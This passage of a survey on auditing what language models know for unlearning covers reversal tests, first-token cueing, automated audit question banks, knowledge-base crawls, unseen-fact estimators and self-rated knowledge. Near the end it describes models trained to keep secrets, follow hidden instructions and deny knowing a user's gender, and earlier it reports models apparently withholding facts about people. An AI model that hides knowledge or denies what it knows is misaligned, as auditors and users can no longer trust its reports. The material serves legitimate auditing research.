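Reversing a question has a much larger effect. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A" (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023). They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the prompt began with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

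Writing a fair reversed question takes care. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always produce a valid inverse. One WikiProfile fact is that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films could have premiered there, so the reversed question has to add the director's name to leave a single answer.

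Reversed questions were no harder in multiple choice, so Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only struggle to recall it in one. But the models may have learned it in only one direction. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can start from the band's name and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson. The wording of that question also rules out another of its options, Friends Again.

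*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt. Some training methods hide words in a sentence and have the model restore them from the words on either side, and models trained this way can answer reversed questions. The researchers examined the internal computations of such models and found that the forward and reversed versions of a fact remained far apart. With one method, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in the sentence, so the models never had to restore it, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. These results suggest that the models stored the two versions separately. The experiments used models of at most four billion parameters and mostly artificial facts, and the classifier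 could detect only linear relationships, so larger models might connect the two versions in some other way.

Until someone settles the question, it is safer to test each direction separately and list it as its own entry. Separate entries would also fit the Challenger experiment by Peleg and colleagues, in which the model no longer gave certain facts when asked directly but still gave them when the questions were reversed.

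### Supplying the first token of the answer

A model that answers wrongly may be close to the right answer or may lack the knowledge entirely. Sok and colleagues developed First-Token Cueing to measure how many errors are of the first kind. They place the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. If the answer is a single token, the cue reveals the whole answer, so their main results use only answers with at least two tokens.

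They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors, and more than 40% for all but the three weakest models, large or small. It also made some right answers wrong. Llama-3.1 70B, for example, made 3,058 errors on 12,253 questions. The cue corrected about 1,430 of those errors (46.7%) but made about 390 of the right answers (4.2%) wrong.

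Several controls show that the cue has to be correct. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In checks on Llama-3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening to the answer did not change accuracy.

However, the first token of the right answer can also serve as a hint. If a tester asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and supplies a "P", a model could guess Paris without knowing the fact. To separate guessing from recognition, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as places. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer, choosing pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates.

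If the cue only helped a model guess, the model should be equally confident continuing from the right token or the wrong one. The four models tested were more confident after the right token on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence that the models recognise some correct starts, but the preference is modest, and the right and wrong tokens each changed the model's answer on most questions. Some of the answers corrected by the cue are therefore probably good guesses.

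Letting the models reason without a cue gave similar evidence. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 reasoned answers per question from Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For the 8B model, at least one answer was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrects, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat this as a sign that the facts are encoded. Their criterion is looser than WikiProfile's, which excludes thinking and requires more than half of the answers to be right.

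First-Token Cueing measures whether a model can recover a fact that the tester already has. The cue comes from the reference answer, so it cannot add an unknown fact to an inventory. Sok and colleagues tried to do without that answer by starting Llama-3.1 8B's reply with each of 36 characters and keeping the continuation that the model scored highest. For two-thirds of the questions, one of the continuations was right. But the model usually scored its own wrong start higher, and the search gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that follows several candidate answers at once.

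### Covering a whole body of text

The formats above decide how well a test measures each fact. Whether the bank contains the right facts is a separate problem, and small banks can leave large gaps. MUSE uses 100 questions to check whether a model has forgotten the contents of a large collection of text. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, built a system called HANKER to write many more automatically. It works in three steps:

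1. A program extracts facts from the forget set and the retain set as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). Together the triples form a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them.
2. The system deletes from the first graph any fact that also appears in the second.
3. A language model writes up to five questions about each remaining fact, using the triple and the passage it came from.

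HANKER extracted 24,763 facts from MUSE's news articles, kept 16,912 of them and produced 69,609 questions. It produced 111,855 questions for the Harry Potter books. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures for a system called LUCID. This appears to be the published version of the same work, so it does not count as a second result.

The HANKER paper emphasizes that HANKER detects hundreds of times as many remembered facts as MUSE, but it also uses about 700 times as many questions on the news articles, so percentages give a better comparison than counts. The exact criterion in the table requires the model's reply to contain every word of the reference answer. The looser criterion uses another model to judge whether the reply and the reference answer agree in meaning.

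| Model (news articles) | MUSE, exact | HANKER, exact | MUSE, meaning | HANKER, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33% | 6.7% | 19% | 33.9% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained text | 18% | 5.3% | 3% | 31.1% |
| NPO with training on retained text | 27% | 6.4% | 13% | 33.7% |
| NPO with a penalty for changing retained text | 19% | 5.4% | 6% | 31.0% |
| Task vector | 33% | 7.0% | 10% | 34.2% |

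(The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters.) By the looser criterion, gradient ascent appeared to remove 16 of the 19 facts that the model remembered when tested with MUSE's questions, a reduction of 84%. On HANKER's questions, the reduction was only 8%. The two sets of questions differ in content and difficulty as well as size, so it isn't clear how much of the discrepancy comes from MUSE's narrow coverage.

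A model can score zero on a short test and still retain a good deal of knowledge. After NPO with training on retained text, the model tested on the books gave exact answers to none of MUSE's 100 questions but to 1,435 of HANKER's. Those 1,435 are only 1.3% of HANKER's questions, so a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a quarter of the time.

Generating questions automatically also introduces errors. The team checked the facts extracted from 100 passages in each collection and found that 76% were accurate for the news articles and 61% for the books. The generated answers matched their passages more often, 91% and 84% of the time, because the question writer could also see the original text. A developer who copied the extracted facts directly into a forget set would therefore add many false ones.

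Facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set distorted the scores further. The model is supposed to keep these facts, so a right answer about them is not a failure of unlearning. Removing the questions about them cut the number of news questions by 45%, from 126,224 to 69,609. The number of remembered answers fell by more, 71–73% on the exact criterion and 58–59% on the looser one. The model therefore answered the removed questions correctly more often than the rest, perhaps because it had seen those facts more than once. Including these questions raised average scores for remembered knowledge by 20–26% on a measure of word overlap and by 32–35% on agreement in meaning, which would make unlearning look less effective than it was.

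HANKER removes facts that the two sets share, but it still has about four questions per remaining fact and counts each question separately, so a fact with five questions has five times the weight of a fact with one. For an inventory, it would be better to combine the answers for each fact first, as WikiProfile does.

### Facts that nobody asks about

HANKER can cover a text thoroughly because someone has supplied it, but a developer who wants to know everything a pretrained model has learned about a subject or a person has no such text. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses the term "availability bias" for the resulting gap, in which a model may have substantial knowledge that no test measures because nobody wrote a question about it. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) likewise says that benchmarks "can only reveal knowledge that somebody thought to ask about".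 Better grading, more samples and reversed questions improve the measurement of facts already in the question bank, but they don't add missing topics.

Question banks also favour facts that suit the format. WikiProfile kept fewer than half of its 5,000 sampled facts, largely because the others could not be turned into a full set of unambiguous, non-trivial questions with one answer each. Explanations and practical skills rarely meet those conditions. A bank of short-answer questions might show that a model can name a piece of laboratory equipment without testing whether the model can explain how to use it.

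## Extracting knowledge in bulk and estimating what was missed

A crawl takes its topics from the model's own answers, so nobody has to think of the right questions in advance. A program asks the model for all the facts it can give about one subject, picks out the names in the answer, and asks about each of those. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues crawled GPT-4o-mini this way in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) and called the result GPTKB.

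### How a crawl works

Hu and colleagues started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents long before the web. They say that almost any well-connected starting point, or seed, would have done as well, since the crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. It repeats four steps:

1. The program prompts the model for all the facts it knows about an entity, which is anything with a name of its own. The model replies in triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
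2. The same model sorts the objects into named entities, such as MIT, and plain values, such as dates.
3. Named entities that are new to the crawl join a queue.
4. The program takes the next entity from the queue and returns to the first step.

The crawl ends when the queue is empty. The prompt includes an instruction to return an empty list if the model does not know the subject, and a note that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more about a very popular subject but only 5 or 10 about a less popular one. The number of facts varied too little between famous and obscure subjects without this guidance, but the answers given with it cluster around the suggested figures: 860,000 entities have ten triples each and 66,000 have 50. How much a crawl records about a subject therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what the model knows.

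Models generate different names for the same thing, so the raw triples contain many duplicates. After the crawl for the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues combined relation names with similar meanings, which reduced the number of names from 788,000 to 567,000. They also merged the entries for two people if the birth dates matched, the names were very similar and 30% of the triples were identical. Other duplicates remained. For example, the river Elbe has at least five entries, and they don't all give the same length.

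In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) moved the merging into the crawl. Whenever the model outputs an object, the program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names, each with a short description. A second model then classifies the object as one of these or as a new entity. This also separates things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. The new version, GPTKB 2.0, combined 2.3 million names into 1.6 million entities and kept 309 faculties of law separate. Of 100 sampled merges of two different names, 91 were correct.

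The table compares the three large crawls. The middle one comes from Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
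| Sampled triples confirmed as true | 31% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| Sampled triples judged false | 7% | 19.5% | 2% |

The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of checks. In the first crawl, another 61% of the triples were plausible but had no direct support in the web pages that the checking program found. The researchers stopped the first two crawls ten steps from Bush, so neither shows how much more the model would have produced.

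### How far repeated crawls agree

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested the method on three topics small enough for a crawl to finish: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40 index of German companies. They told GPT-4.1-mini to return nothing about subjects outside the topic, and ran each crawl ten times with identical settings. All 30 crawls ended without intervention.

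| Topic | Entities per run | Triples per run | Exact overlap of entities | Entities with a close match in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 | 11,671 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 1,137 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 1,656 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

Exact overlap is the number of entities that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. For Babylon, about a third of the combined list matched exactly. If two runs are the same size, each contains about half of the other's entities. Some mismatches are only differences in wording, which is why the last column is higher.

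Individual triples varied even more. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, but 32,461 of these appeared in only one run and 1,160 appeared in all ten. These counts treat a reworded triple as a new one.

To find out why entities went missing, the researchers examined 20 that the first Babylon run had found and the second had not. Five were in the second run under slightly different names, and two were there as plain values. In three cases the model had omitted the fact that led to the entity. The other ten, including the king Tushratta, were missing because the second run never reached the entities that had led to them. The program never asked the model about Tushratta, so his absence doesn't show whether the model knows who he was.

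Agreement was lowest for obscure entities. Exact overlap was 0.22 among Babylon entities with no entry in Wikidata, a large public database, and 0.51 among the quarter of listed entities with the most Wikidata statements. A single crawl is therefore least reliable for the obscure facts that developers often want to remove.

Changing the seed or making the model's choice of tokens more random had almost no effect on these results, but changing the language had a large effect. Giordano and Razniewski ran the Babylon crawl once in each of ten languages, and stopped the Italian, German and French runs after 96 hours, before they had finished. The model kept producing small variations on existing names, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian. After translation into English,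 the exact overlap was only 0.06, although noise in the translations accounts for some of the disagreement.

Whether a crawl ended also depended on the model. Of the five other models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities after 96 hours, most of them apparently invented or off topic, and Teuken 7B got stuck repeating one syllable in the name of a Babylonian king.

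Anyone can now run such tests with GPTKB Studio, a free web tool in which the user chooses a model, a topic and a spending limit. Giordano and colleagues used it to repeat the Babylon crawl with Llama 3.3 70B. Three runs averaged 1,561 entities without merging, compared with 662 with merging during the crawl, because the program no longer queried the same thing under several names. The German and Italian crawls ended with this model, so language alone did not cause the earlier failures. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished quickly in the earlier study, was still running after six hours. Whether a crawl ends may therefore depend more on the combination of model, language and software than on the extent of the model's knowledge.

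Merging also introduces errors. One of the researchers checked 61 merges, and an estimated 78% were correct after weighting by type. One wrong merge treated the German word for "sun god" as another name for the god Shamash. Such a mistake can attach a fact to the wrong subject or hide an entity that should have its own entry.

### Why a crawl gives a lower bound mixed with false statements

A crawl records only what a model outputs in reply to one kind of prompt, so its true entries are a lower bound on what the model knows. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski gave the GPTKB prompt to 20 models and compared the replies with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages about 500 subjects. No model's replies contained more than 35% of the reference facts. The models cannot have learned all of those facts, so the missing facts include some they did not know as well as some they knew but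 did not output.

Comparing a model's replies at different levels of reasoning effort can give some idea of how much it leaves out. When Claude Opus 4.6 used high instead of low effort, the share of reference facts in its replies rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and the number of subjects for which it returned an empty list fell from 90 to 15. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so the low-effort replies had presumably left out many facts that the model had encoded. Effort made little difference for the other two models tested this way, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

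Gaps are also visible within a crawl. The first GPTKB contains 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, but only 8,000 of them have a matching triple in the reverse direction.

Some of the extracted triples are false, so their total number is not a lower bound on what the model knows. Giordano and Razniewski gave three models the names of 100 things that do not exist, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. GPT-5.4 supplied 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 supplied 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout supplied 617 about 91. In a crawl, an invented name can be added to the queue and lead to further inventions. The first GPTKB includes a series of fictional agents whose numbers the model seems to have made up as it went along.

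This matters for unlearning because, as Kim and colleagues found, facts that a model never learned cause much of the collateral damage when they get into a forget set. One remedy is to keep only triples that recur across runs. For the final versions of their three small crawls, Giordano and Razniewski kept triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, which left 12,738 for Babylon. This rule should remove many one-off inventions, but it will also remove true facts that the model states only occasionally, which tend to concern obscure subjects. It will keep any error that the model makes consistently. A developer might want some of these errors on the list, since a model can learn a false claim about a person from its training data and repeat it.

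### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Repeated runs also help estimate how much is still missing. If most items have turned up many times, another run will probably add little, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably others that no run has produced yet.

A method for calculating this dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story of the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. To predict how many new species another two years would bring, the statisticians Good and Toulmin alternately add and subtract these counts:

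118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The same sum works for the Babylon crawls if we count the runs in which each triple appeared instead of the butterflies caught of each species. There were 32,461 triples in exactly one run, 8,121 in exactly two and 3,705 in exactly three. Using all the counts, up to the 1,160 triples that appeared in all ten runs, the sum predicts about 25,700 new triples from ten more runs. Many of these would be known facts in new words, and some would be false. The method can't estimate how much of the new output would be knowledge.

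Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, therefore check and merge answers before counting them. In their method, KnowSum, they send a model the same prompt many times, discard answers that an outside source does not confirm, and group different names for the same item. They then count how many items appeared once, twice and so on, and use the counts to estimate how many items have not appeared.

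The simple alternating sum fails when the prediction looks much further ahead than the data. Let *t* be the number of future samples divided by the number already taken. The general formula multiplies the count of items seen *s* times by *t*^*s*, so if *t* is 10, each item seen five times contributes 100,000 to the total. The smoothed Good-Turing formula, which KnowSum uses, shrinks these weights and ignores items seen more than *k* times. If *n*ₛ is the number of items seen exactly *s* times, then

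predicted unseen items = *h*₁*n*₁ + *h*₂*n*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*n*ₖ

*h*ₛ = −(−*t*)^*s* × Pr[*B* ≥ *s*]

Here *B* is the number of heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(*t* + 1).

Suppose a model has named 100 different theorems, of which 40 appeared once and 20 appeared twice. To predict what the same number of samples again would add, set *t* = 1, and let *k* = 2. The coin is then fair. The chance of at least one head in two tosses is 0.75 and the chance of two heads is 0.25, so *h*₁ = 0.75 and *h*₂ = −0.25. The prediction is

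0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 unseen theorems

The estimated total is 125, and the seen share, which Li and colleagues call the seen knowledge ratio, is 100/125 = 0.8.

The formula assumes that every sample is an independent draw from the same fixed distribution. In KnowSum, separate replies are independent, but the items within a reply are not, because each reply is a list of 20 theorems or 50 diseases and a model writing a list usually avoids repeating items. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that when items occur in groups like this, the error of the unsmoothed formula has an additional part that depends on which items tend to occur together.

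A more serious difficulty is that KnowSum's published totals extrapolate much further than its tests did. Li and colleagues tested it by hiding part of their data and predicting the hidden part. The predictions were close, but the tests only went up to *t* = 3, and the published totals use *t* = 100. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the distribution, predictions are reliable only up to a *t* proportional to the logarithm of the number of samples. For the 600,000 theorem names requested from each model, that logarithm is about 13.

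Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around *t* = 80. The formula makes the estimate level off whatever the data, so this plateau doesn't show that the models had little knowledge left to extract. In the example above, the prediction is 25 for *t* = 1, 53 for *t* = 10 and 59 for *t* = 100, and it can never exceed 2 × 40 − 20 = 60. This limit comes from fixing *k* at 2, and would be the same if the model could name thousands more theorems.

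### Results on theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues published their results in June 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They counted a theorem only if it appeared on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sites, and a disease only if it matched a standard medical catalogue. The table gives the results for six of the models.

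| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Seen share | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Seen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
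| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but fewer of its theorems were rare, so its estimated total is lower. Li and colleagues see this reversed ranking as a strength of the method, since the newer model probably does know more.

Other results are hard to believe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is estimated to know 201 theorems, about a sixth of the figure for Mistral 7B, an early and much weaker model. It is far more likely that Claude kept listing the same famous theorems than that it knew so few. The estimates also contradict each other. Mistral 7B is estimated to know 1,276 human diseases in total but 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, which are a subset. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the estimate for theorems alone exceeds the estimate for theorems, lemmas, laws and similar results together.

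KnowSum counts names, and a model that can name a theorem may not be able to state it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the problem of estimating knowledge that is harder to count, such as proof techniques.

### What more sampling cannot reveal

Li and colleagues found that their estimate of everything a model has encoded depends on how the tester asks, although it should not. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised the estimated total as well as the number of items seen. The estimate therefore describes what one prompt, with one set of sampling settings, would eventually produce.

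The counts don't reflect facts that the prompt never brings out, and Gekhman and colleagues found that such facts exist. Suppose the model in the worked example also knows 500 theorems that it never names. The number of items seen once would still be 40, the number seen twice would still be 20, and the seen share would still be 0.8, even though the model would have named only 100 of the more than 600 theorems it knows.

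Training a model to withhold information creates the same blind spot. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was withholding answers, perhaps because of its safety training. A developer preparing to remove personal information from such a model could repeat the prompt thousands of times, get a seen share close to 1, and still have nothing listed for many of the people concerned.

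Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues searched the GPT-4.1 crawl's entries on 1.2 million people for sensitive details (*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, 2025). They found phone numbers for two people, an email address for one and no postal addresses. GPT-4.1 may have memorised very few contact details, or it may know many more and leave them out when asked for general facts about a person. More runs with the same prompt would not show which is true. A tester would have to ask for the details directly and, if the model refused, use a method that doesn't rely on its answers.

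## Asking the model what it knows

Testers can also ask a model about its knowledge. To find out what it has memorised about a person, they might ask "Do you know where she was born?", "What do you know about her?" or "Are you withholding anything about her?" These requests can fail because the model misjudges what it knows, doesn't recall a fact when asked for a list, or withholds it because of its training.

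### Measures of self-rated knowledge

The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the model writes a number such as "90%" next to its answer. Testers with access to a model's probabilities can use two other measures, which go back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*:

- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when researchers show it one of its own answers and ask whether the answer is correct.
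- P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it proposes any answer, that it will get a question right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a small extra output on the model to produce this number.

Later work often skips the extra training. Researchers ask the model whether it can answer a question and compute a rating, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the rating is 0.75.

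Ratings are calibrated if the model is right about 75% of the time when it gives a rating of 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and its P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. When the model was trained to predict P(IK) on trivia, P(IK) still helped separate the mathematics and coding questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were often wrong. A developer taking an inventory of what a model knows about an unusual subject might therefore trust the ranking of the ratings more than their values.

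### How well current models rate themselves

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

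Some questions asked for a particular word from a well-known book. These questions produced most of the refusals, which came mainly from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models and usually cited copyright. The benchmark counts a refusal as 25% confidence, the same as a guess. A developer who wants to remove copyrighted text would have to separate refusals from guesses.

Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open problems in geometry. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of them. Both tests involve more than recalling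 facts, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a model can report what it knows.

*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), tests recall with 6,000 questions that models are told to answer only if confident. GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, got 39% right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but gave wrong answers to only 26% of the rest. The fact that a model answers a question is therefore a poor sign that it knows the answer, unless the tester already knows how readily that model guesses.

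*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked them whether they knew the answers. The last two columns of the table are derived from the paper's figures.

| Model | Claims to know | Wrong when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing | Claims to know, among questions it gets right | Claims to know, among questions it gets wrong |
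|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 92.6% | 12.3% | 54.0% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 6.7% | 77.0% | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 81.8% | 84% | 53% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know the answers to 17.8% of the questions, but it got most of those questions right. An inventory based on its claims would omit about 16% of the facts it could state. For Gemini 3 Flash, the inventory would omit only about 3%, but the model also claimed to know the answers to most of the questions it got wrong.

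Park and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called *d*′. They convert each percentage to a position on the standard normal curve and subtract the second from the first. Claude's score is 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95, GPT 5.2's is 0.94 and Gemini's is 0.68. A score of zero would mean that the claims carry no information, and Park and colleagues describe 1.0 as moderate. They also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rewards for both correct answers and correct self-ratings, which raised its score from 0.29 to 1.02. The fine-tuned model was still wrong on 30% of the questions it claimed to know and right on 31% of those it denied knowing.

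In *HalluHard* (2026), models declined to answer more often when a research paper or artwork was invented than when it was real but obscure. Asking a model whether it recognises a name may help keep fictional entries out of an inventory, but it is probably less useful for finding the limits of what the model knows about obscure real people.

### Whether a model has inside information

A model may accurately rate whether it can answer a question only because the question is easy or hard for every model. Another model's rating would then be just as accurate, and asking the model itself would add nothing. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

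In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for this advantage inside the models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. For most of the models, the two kinds of probe worked about equally well. But pairs of models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so knowing what one could answer helped predict what the other could. On questions that only one of the pair got right, using the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

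So these models, with seven to nine billion parameters, have some private information about which facts they can recall, but their self-ratings don't necessarily use it. In one study described by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In another, models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes that advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and cautions that the result doesn't show that the model is aware of how it processes information.

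### CONFS: from a model's own account to a forget set

Self-ratings require the tester to supply each question. Kim and colleagues designed CONFS to start from nothing but a person's name. It builds a forget set in five steps:

1. **Confession.** The program asks the target model five times for everything it remembers about the person, and tells it not to speculate.
2. **Triples.** GPT-4o turns each claim into triples and splits claims that contain several facts, such as a university and a degree.
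3. **Follow-up questions.** GPT-4o looks for objects that might have a further detail, such as a book with a publication year. The program asks the target model for that detail, and the model can reply "UNKNOWN".
4. **Question writing.** GPT-4o writes one question for each fact, or two if the fact has an added detail.
5. **Consistency filter.** The target model answers each question five times, and a small classifier estimates the probability that each reply contradicts the original answer. The question stays if the average is below 0.7.

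The filter is fairly lenient. If the classifier is certain that three replies contradict the original answer and two do not, the average is 0.6 and the question stays.

Kim and colleagues tested CONFS on a model fine-tuned on 400 question-answer pairs about 20 of TOFU's invented authors. In the table, recall is the share of those 400 pairs that the list covers, and precision is the share of items in the list that match one of the pairs.

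| How the list was made | Questions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall by a language model | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| Style of an existing benchmark | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without follow-up questions or filter | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| CONFS with follow-up questions, no filter | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The filter improved precision the most, removing 457 questions without lowering recall. However, 54% of the final list counted as never learned, the lowest share among the three methods compared earlier.

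The low recall is more striking because the model had learned almost all of the facts. When Kim and colleagues asked it the original 400 questions, its answers had an overlap score of 0.979 out of 1 with the correct ones, but its own account covered only 38% of the pairs. Fine-tuning had just taught it these facts, so a pretrained model asked about an obscure person might well leave out more.

Part of the shortfall comes from the strict matching rule, which gives CONFS no credit when it covers an answer's several facts in separate questions. More than half of the missed pairs had at least one of their facts on the list. Counting these pairs would raise coverage to about 69% or more, but some of the partial matches are doubtful. In one, the original fact is that an author was born in Dhaka, but the CONFS question asks where he "is located".

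An incomplete list can still be useful for unlearning. With gradient ascent, the CONFS list lowered the average probability of correct answers about the target authors from 0.990 to 0.372, compared with 0.303 for the true list and 0.540 for free recall. The probability for other authors ended at 0.621 with the CONFS list and 0.331 with the true list. The advantage was much smaller on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real public figures. There, gradient ascent reduced the overlap with correct answers from 0.521 to 0.060 using CONFS and 0.065 using the benchmark's own list.

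### Why a consistent falsehood passes the filter

Like the rule of keeping only triples that recur across crawls, the consistency filter lets through any error the model repeats. Suppose a model has learned nothing about an author's father but answers "a teacher" every time because that is its most likely guess. The answers don't contradict each other, so the claim goes into the forget set.

Kim and colleagues accept this deliberately. They count a fact as memorised if the model reproduces it consistently, and they keep stable falsehoods because users would still see them. This makes sense for someone who objects to a model's output about them, but less sense for a developer trying to remove the influence of particular documents, since the falsehoods may not come from those documents.

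Removing a stable falsehood might also do less collateral damage than removing other material the model never learned, because the model already gives the falsehood a high probability, as it does a memorised fact. Kim and colleagues did not test this separately.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Asking whether a model is withholding something is hard to evaluate, because a tester usually can't tell an honest denial from a false one. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, dealt with this by training three kinds of model with known secrets:

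- A word-game model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never uses it. The word does not appear in its training examples.
- A hidden-instruction model follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but does not reveal what it says.
- A user-gender model gives advice that assumes the user is a man, or in another version a woman, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

The researchers first confirmed that each model could use its secret. For example, when they asked the word-game model for hints about any word, it chose the secret one. They then gave a smaller language model, the auditor, a reply from the secret-keeping model and the results of various techniques for drawing out the secret. The auditor had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

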